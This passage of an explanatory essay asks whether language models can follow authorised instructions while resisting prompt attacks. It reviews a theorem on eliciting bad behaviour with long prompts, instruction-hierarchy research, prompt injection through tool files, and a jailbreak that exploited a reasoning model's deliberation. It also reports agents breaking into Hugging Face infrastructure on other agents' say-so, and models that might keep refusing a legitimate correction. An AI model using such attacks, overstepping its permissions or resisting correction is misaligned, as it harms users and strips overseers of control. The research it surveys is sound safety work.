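Liu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled test of size, comparing Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B. After eight examples of bad financial advice, the 7B model gave misaligned answers 2.7% of the time and the larger models gave none. When the same advice appeared as documents, the 7B model's rate was 2.0%, so the examples may have had little to do with its misaligned answers. The effect was too small at every size to show whether scale makes a model's values easier or harder to shift.

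## Can steerability be kept without the vulnerability?

Making a model larger or giving it more post-training does not reliably stop prompts from corrupting it. Developers could make models less responsive to prompts, but the models would then be less useful. A better solution would be a model that responds only to the people entitled to steer it, though some researchers doubt that this is possible.

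### One ability, two uses

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that the ability to learn from the prompt makes models both useful and open to attack. Developers also rely on this ability for safety. In 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat told a journalist that it was in love with him and desired destruction. Microsoft added a few lines to the system prompt, including an order to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience, and the chatbot behaved much better. Both the fix and the attacks work because a few sentences can change a model's behaviour.

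On this view, longer prompts help both developers and attackers by leaving more room for their instructions. Millière also cites evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes which task a model infers from a prompt, and leaves intact the harmful abilities the model gained in pretraining. In one study, further training on just 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs almost completely undid a model's safety training. Putting such examples in a prompt might temporarily do the same.

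This makes the link between usefulness and vulnerability plausible, but doesn't show that it is unavoidable. A model can still use an ability for one purpose and not another if it learns when to apply it. The 8B model that learned to resist many-shot attacks but can still learn from harmless examples is a small counterexample.

### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, put a version of the argument into mathematics. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

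P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P is the probability that the model gives to a text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities under the bad and good parts, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
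- Each sentence written by the bad part adds, on average, more than β to the log odds in favour of that part.

Then for any small margin ε, some prompt with a length of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) ÷ β

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. In other words, the model ends up behaving almost as badly as its bad part.

The proof adds up log odds, as the Bayesian formula for flipped labels does. The log odds of the bad part start at about −log(1/α), and each suitable sentence adds at least β on average, so the bad part dominates after enough sentences. Suppose log(1/α) is 20, which gives the bad part a weight of about two in a billion, and β is 10. With ε at 0.01, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. Safety training that doubled log(1/α) to 40 would cut the weight to about four in a billion billion, but the attacker would need only two more sentences.

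Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If a company puts a well-behaved system prompt first, the attacker needs extra text roughly in proportion to that prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more. If the company generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one, this adds only a log n term to the formula. In the example above, choosing from 1,000 answers would add less than one sentence to the text the attacker needs.

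The researchers tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show unwanted behaviour and used its sentences as the prompt. The original model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, as predicted from the fitted values, and the standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The estimate of β was five times as high in the chat model as in the base model. From this, the researchers conjecture that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but makes each prompt sentence more effective at evoking it. The behaviours tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which developers have much less reason to train against than against helping with weapons.

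### What the theorem leaves out

A popular summary of the theorem, that a long enough prompt can elicit any behaviour with a non-zero probability, isn't true of every possible model. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and write a bad sentence one time in a thousand. No prompt could make this model's bad behaviour more likely, even though its probability is never zero. The model can't be split into two parts that meet the theorem's conditions, because no part of it keeps behaving badly from one sentence to the next.

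The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the model infers from the prompt which part to act like and continues accordingly. Real models do something like this when they adopt a persona or continue a series of harmful examples, but the coin-toss experiments showed that they are only roughly Bayesian.

The prompt also has to fit in the model's context window, but that offers little protection if three sentences are enough. The limit would matter more if each sentence added less evidence than the last, as happened with the persona examples. Even then, some models accept prompts long enough to give an attacker plenty of room.

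Filters outside the model are a more serious exception. The theorem covers what a model writes, and a company can run a second model that blocks dangerous answers before anyone sees them. A filter can withhold every answer, whereas choosing the best of n answers always gives the user one of them. An attacker may be able to fool the filter too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work.

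The guarantee also fails if training has removed the behaviour, because log(1/α) is infinite when α is zero. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so α may never be exactly zero. But a model that has learned no virology is very unlikely to produce a working protocol, even if the prompt gets it to comply. The theorem covers only whether the next sentence is bad, not whether a long answer would help an attacker.

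The theorem treats a prompt as a single string, regardless of who wrote each part. In practice, companies mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a web page, and an attacker usually controls only some of it. If a model will do something only when the developer asks, some prompt elicits the behaviour, but an attacker may be unable to send it. So the theorem doesn't rule out a model that developers can steer but attackers can't.

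### Ranking the speakers

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking that models are trained to follow when instructions from different sources conflict. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the idea in 2024. The company now ranks the model provider's system message first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message and the output of tools such as a search engine.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule by starting with every possible reply and working down the ranking, with each instruction ruling out the replies that break it. The model ignores any instruction that would rule out all the remaining replies. Suppose a developer requires answers in JSON, a data format. If a user asks for French, the model should reply in JSON with French text, which satisfies both instructions. If the user asks for plain prose, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should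 still reply in JSON.

Training a model to do this is hard. The model may break the rule because the task itself is difficult, and a model that grades its answers may reward the wrong ones. The OpenAI researchers therefore used very simple tasks that a short computer program could grade, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. Another model wrote messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break these rules and revised them after each attempt. GPT-5-Mini then learned by reinforcement learning to follow the higher-ranked instruction. A model can also learn to refuse whenever it sees a word like "password", so some tasks rewarded GPT-5-Mini for sharing a password that the developer had said wasn't confidential.

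| Measure | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| Planted instructions resisted in OpenAI's own test | 44 | 100 |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 | 71 | 66 |

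The fall in unsafe behaviour is the most important result for this question. The training tasks included no requests for dangerous help, because a simple program can't grade those reliably. Yet the model became better at following a written safety policy when users asked for something the policy prohibited. It responded more to the authorised text and less to the unauthorised text, which is the separation Millière thought difficult. The model also stayed about as helpful as before on these safety tests.

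The separation made people slightly less likely to prefer the trained model's ordinary chat answers. Leaving out the tasks that discouraged needless refusals raised the average score on conflicts from 94.1% to 95.7%, but lowered helpfulness on the safety tests from 77.3% to 61.3%. Careful training avoided most of this loss in helpfulness.

Determined attackers still got through. The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could keep revising their attempts and shared a bounty if they succeeded. Their success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, but they made an average of 52 attempts on each task. A monitor that checked the model's answers reduced the share of tasks they broke from 11.7% to 7.1%. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the improved one, the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily. They taught the ranking to only one model, so the results don't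 show whether larger models learn it more easily.

### More conflicts to learn from

In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for information that might help them. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) cites this as a failure of the instruction hierarchy. A lower-ranked message was enough to do real damage without an attack by an outsider.

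Chen and colleagues distinguish goals, which specify what to do, from constraints, which limit how to do it. OpenAI's training set and a similar one from the chipmaker NVIDIA contained no conflicts between two goals. The researchers created 9,544 such conflicts from pairs of instructions that operate on each other. In one pair, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message tells it to swap the capital and lower-case letters in the system message. The model should put tags around the user's request without carrying it out.

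Few people would send a model such a prompt, but training on these pairs improved behaviour on realistic tasks. Performance when instructions conflicted, as a share of performance when they didn't, rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. In one test, a user asked for a summary of some code, and a file in the code contained an instruction to run an installer. The original Qwen model tried to run it, while the trained one wrote the summary and asked before installing anything. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the gains might shrink against an attacker who had studied the trained models.

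### Does the ranking get stronger with size?

If larger models are better at sticking to a goal when others compete with it, they might also be better at sticking to the developer's goal over a user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose, with one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Each of the eight models followed at least 94% of the instructions when nothing contradicted them, so their failures when instructions conflicted weren't due to a lack of ability.

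A model might follow the system prompt only because it comes first. The researchers therefore also put both instructions in the user's message and calculated

system effect = rate of following the system prompt − rate of following the same instruction when both are in the user's message

The effect was −0.03 for Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in its family, +0.19 for E4B and +0.45 for the 31B model. This is some of the clearest evidence that scale can strengthen authorised control in particular, because the comparison removes any general tendency to follow the first instruction.

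But model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, and its system effect was −0.29, meaning that an instruction lost influence when it moved into the system prompt. Gemma 3 27B is nearly as large as the biggest Gemma 4 model, but its system effect was +0.02. This is probably because its prompt format joins system text to the user's message instead of marking it separately.

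Using Llama's activations, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict with 97% accuracy which of the conflicting instructions it would follow, compared with 80% using the type of conflict and its wording. On four of the conflicts, steering those activations raised the rate at which Llama followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The activations predicted which instruction Llama would follow, but that doesn't mean it recognised which one it should follow and failed to act on it, like a 3-year-old in the card-sorting task. The conflicts also concerned only format, wording and style, so the results may not apply to safety.

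### Where the ranking still fails

The order of instructions can matter more than their rank. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models with 0.6B to 122B parameters the same instructions in different positions and under different roles. The first of two conflicting instructions won 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. In every Qwen model, an operator's policy in the opening system message lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which were trained on the instruction hierarchy, usually followed the policy when they acted at all.

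More surprisingly, when models chose a tool or where to write a file, a policy at the start of the prompt won less often as a system message than as a user message labelled as the operator's policy, for every model tested. Among Qwen 3 models answering without extended reasoning, the gap shrank from 49 percentage points at 0.6B to 17 at 14B. In the newer Qwen 3.5 family, it was between 20 and 29 points at every size from 0.8B to 27B, with no clear trend.

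Size helped much more when the prompt spelled out the ranking. Laddha and colleagues gave each instruction a priority number and told the models that the lowest number wins. Without extended reasoning, Qwen 3.5 models followed this rule 51% of the time at 0.8B, 73% at 9B and 94% at 27B. This fits the wider pattern that larger models are better at applying rules stated in the prompt. But they don't necessarily treat the system message as having authority unless told to, and even the explicit ranking wasn't reliable enough to protect anything important.

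Commercial use adds another difficulty because agents read a lot of text that their users didn't write. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-BENCHMARK*, tested 32 model configurations and found overall scores from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over conflicting text from a tool only 69.6% of the time. Models that did well on the first kind of conflict didn't necessarily do well on the second. Several models were better at refusing an unauthorised action than at ignoring planted text that changed the language or facts of their answer. Users would probably be slower to notice a false sentence in a summary than an unexpected purchase.

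### When the speaker is entitled but the request is harmful

Ranking speakers by whose instructions take priority doesn't help much when a harmful request comes from someone the model should normally follow. Suppose a student asks a model to argue for discrimination against some group, as practice for a school debate. The student is entitled to ask for help with debating, and the system prompt may not mention debates. Even if the student is telling the truth, being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm.

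Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, uses cases like this to argue that models need to be able to weigh conflicts between norms for themselves. He calls current alignment shallow because post-training makes harmful abilities harder to reach but doesn't remove them, and because it teaches models how to respond to particular kinds of prompt but not how to reason about competing norms. When two trained tendencies conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which one the model follows. In the terms used earlier, an attacker can then succeed just by making the appeal for help vivid enough for g to exceed h.

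Millière compares these attacks with tricks that people play on each other. For example, a caller claims to be a colleague with a deadline minutes away and asks for access to confidential files. An employee may give in under pressure, but can also stop and ask what would happen if the caller were lying, or whether there is a safer way to help. Psychologists describe this as slow, deliberate thinking overriding a quick response. To do the same, he thinks, a model would need to notice that norms conflict, judge how much each one matters in that case, weigh them to settle the conflict, and act on the result.

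The distinction resembles the third transition in children's self-control, when they begin to decide when control is needed. An instruction hierarchy improves control in response to signals by specifying whose signals count. A child with such a ranking would ignore an older brother who wants the toys thrown downstairs, if a parent had said something about the toys. Otherwise, the child would have to notice the problem unprompted. The research on children doesn't imply that models will reach this stage as they grow, and Millière bases his own comparison on adults.

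Writing out its reasoning is not enough to protect a model. He tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and found that it sometimes noted a safety concern and then gave the harmful answer anyway. In another case it refused to give a dangerous recipe after writing it out in its visible reasoning. He also found a new attack that exploited the model's deliberation by asking it to consider, one sentence at a time, whether a hateful speech about philosophers would break its rules. The model decided to refuse, then wrote the whole speech as part of the assessment.

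These are a few transcripts from an outdated model, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are today. The claim that people would resist the same tricks is plausible, but no direct comparison backs it up. Millière also says that larger models are no more resistant to attack, whereas several of the newer jailbreak studies found that larger models are less vulnerable.

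Training GPT-5-Mini on trivial rules about words and PINs made it safer, although the training involved no practice in weighing moral considerations. Part of its earlier weakness therefore seems to have been failing to stick to a policy, rather than misjudging which norm mattered more. Noticing a conflict may be a separate problem. When models followed one of two conflicting instructions in experiments by Laddha and colleagues, they mentioned or hedged about the conflict in at most 2.92% of replies. Those conflicts were over file names and formats, though, which give a model less reason to comment than a dangerous request would.

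One alternative is to remove dangerous knowledge from models, which would take away the behaviour the theorem assumes. Millière objects that the same knowledge of chemistry or programming has legitimate uses, and that a model may need it to recognise a dangerous request. He is more hopeful about OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to consult written safety policies in its reasoning before it answers. It reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals in o1, but the model still failed to resist 28% of the strongest attacks on one benchmark.

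### Refusing a correction

A model that can refuse an attacker because of its own values can also refuse a legitimate correction. Suppose a company trains a model not to discuss high doses of a certain drug. The company later learns that hospital staff need this information and changes the system prompt for a hospital's software. A model that follows the ranking will adapt at once, but one that weighs the danger itself might judge the new instruction harmful and keep refusing, for the same reasons it would give to someone pretending to be a doctor.

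If the model's values are sound, this resistance causes the company some inconvenience. If the values are wrong and nobody notices at first, the people who later try to fix them may meet the same resistance as an attacker. *Utility Engineering* reports lower corrigibility scores for larger models, which is a mild reason for concern.

The instruction hierarchy has the opposite weakness, because whoever controls the top of the ranking controls the model. That could be a dishonest developer or a thief with a company's password. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also has this control, since they can write the system prompt themselves. A model that obeys the system prompt more reliably is more dangerous when such people control it.

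The harm a refusal does depends on what the model is refusing. If a model declines to answer a question, its developers can still retrain it or switch it off. A model that hid its values during training, or interfered with a shutdown, would take away that control. Developers could therefore let a model decline a wide range of tasks but never let it obstruct changes to itself. A model with flawed values would still sometimes refuse good requests, but people could correct it.

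Keeping the values in a written policy is another compromise. Deliberative alignment trains models on such policies, and the trained GPT-5-Mini did better with one in its system prompt. A developer can correct a policy in the prompt by editing the text, but the model still has to judge how it applies to an unfamiliar request. An attacker who can edit the policy gains the same power. No policy covers every case, so some judgment has to come from training.

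None of these experiments measured both steerability and vulnerability in the same model. A useful test would be to train models to rely to different degrees on a ranking and on their own judgment. Each model would then receive the same policy change twice, once from its real developer and once from a user posing as the developer. A model that accepted the first and rejected the second would have kept its steerability without the vulnerability, at least for that change. Repeating the test with policies the models had been trained to consider harmful would show how much legitimate correction they give up in order to resist attackers.
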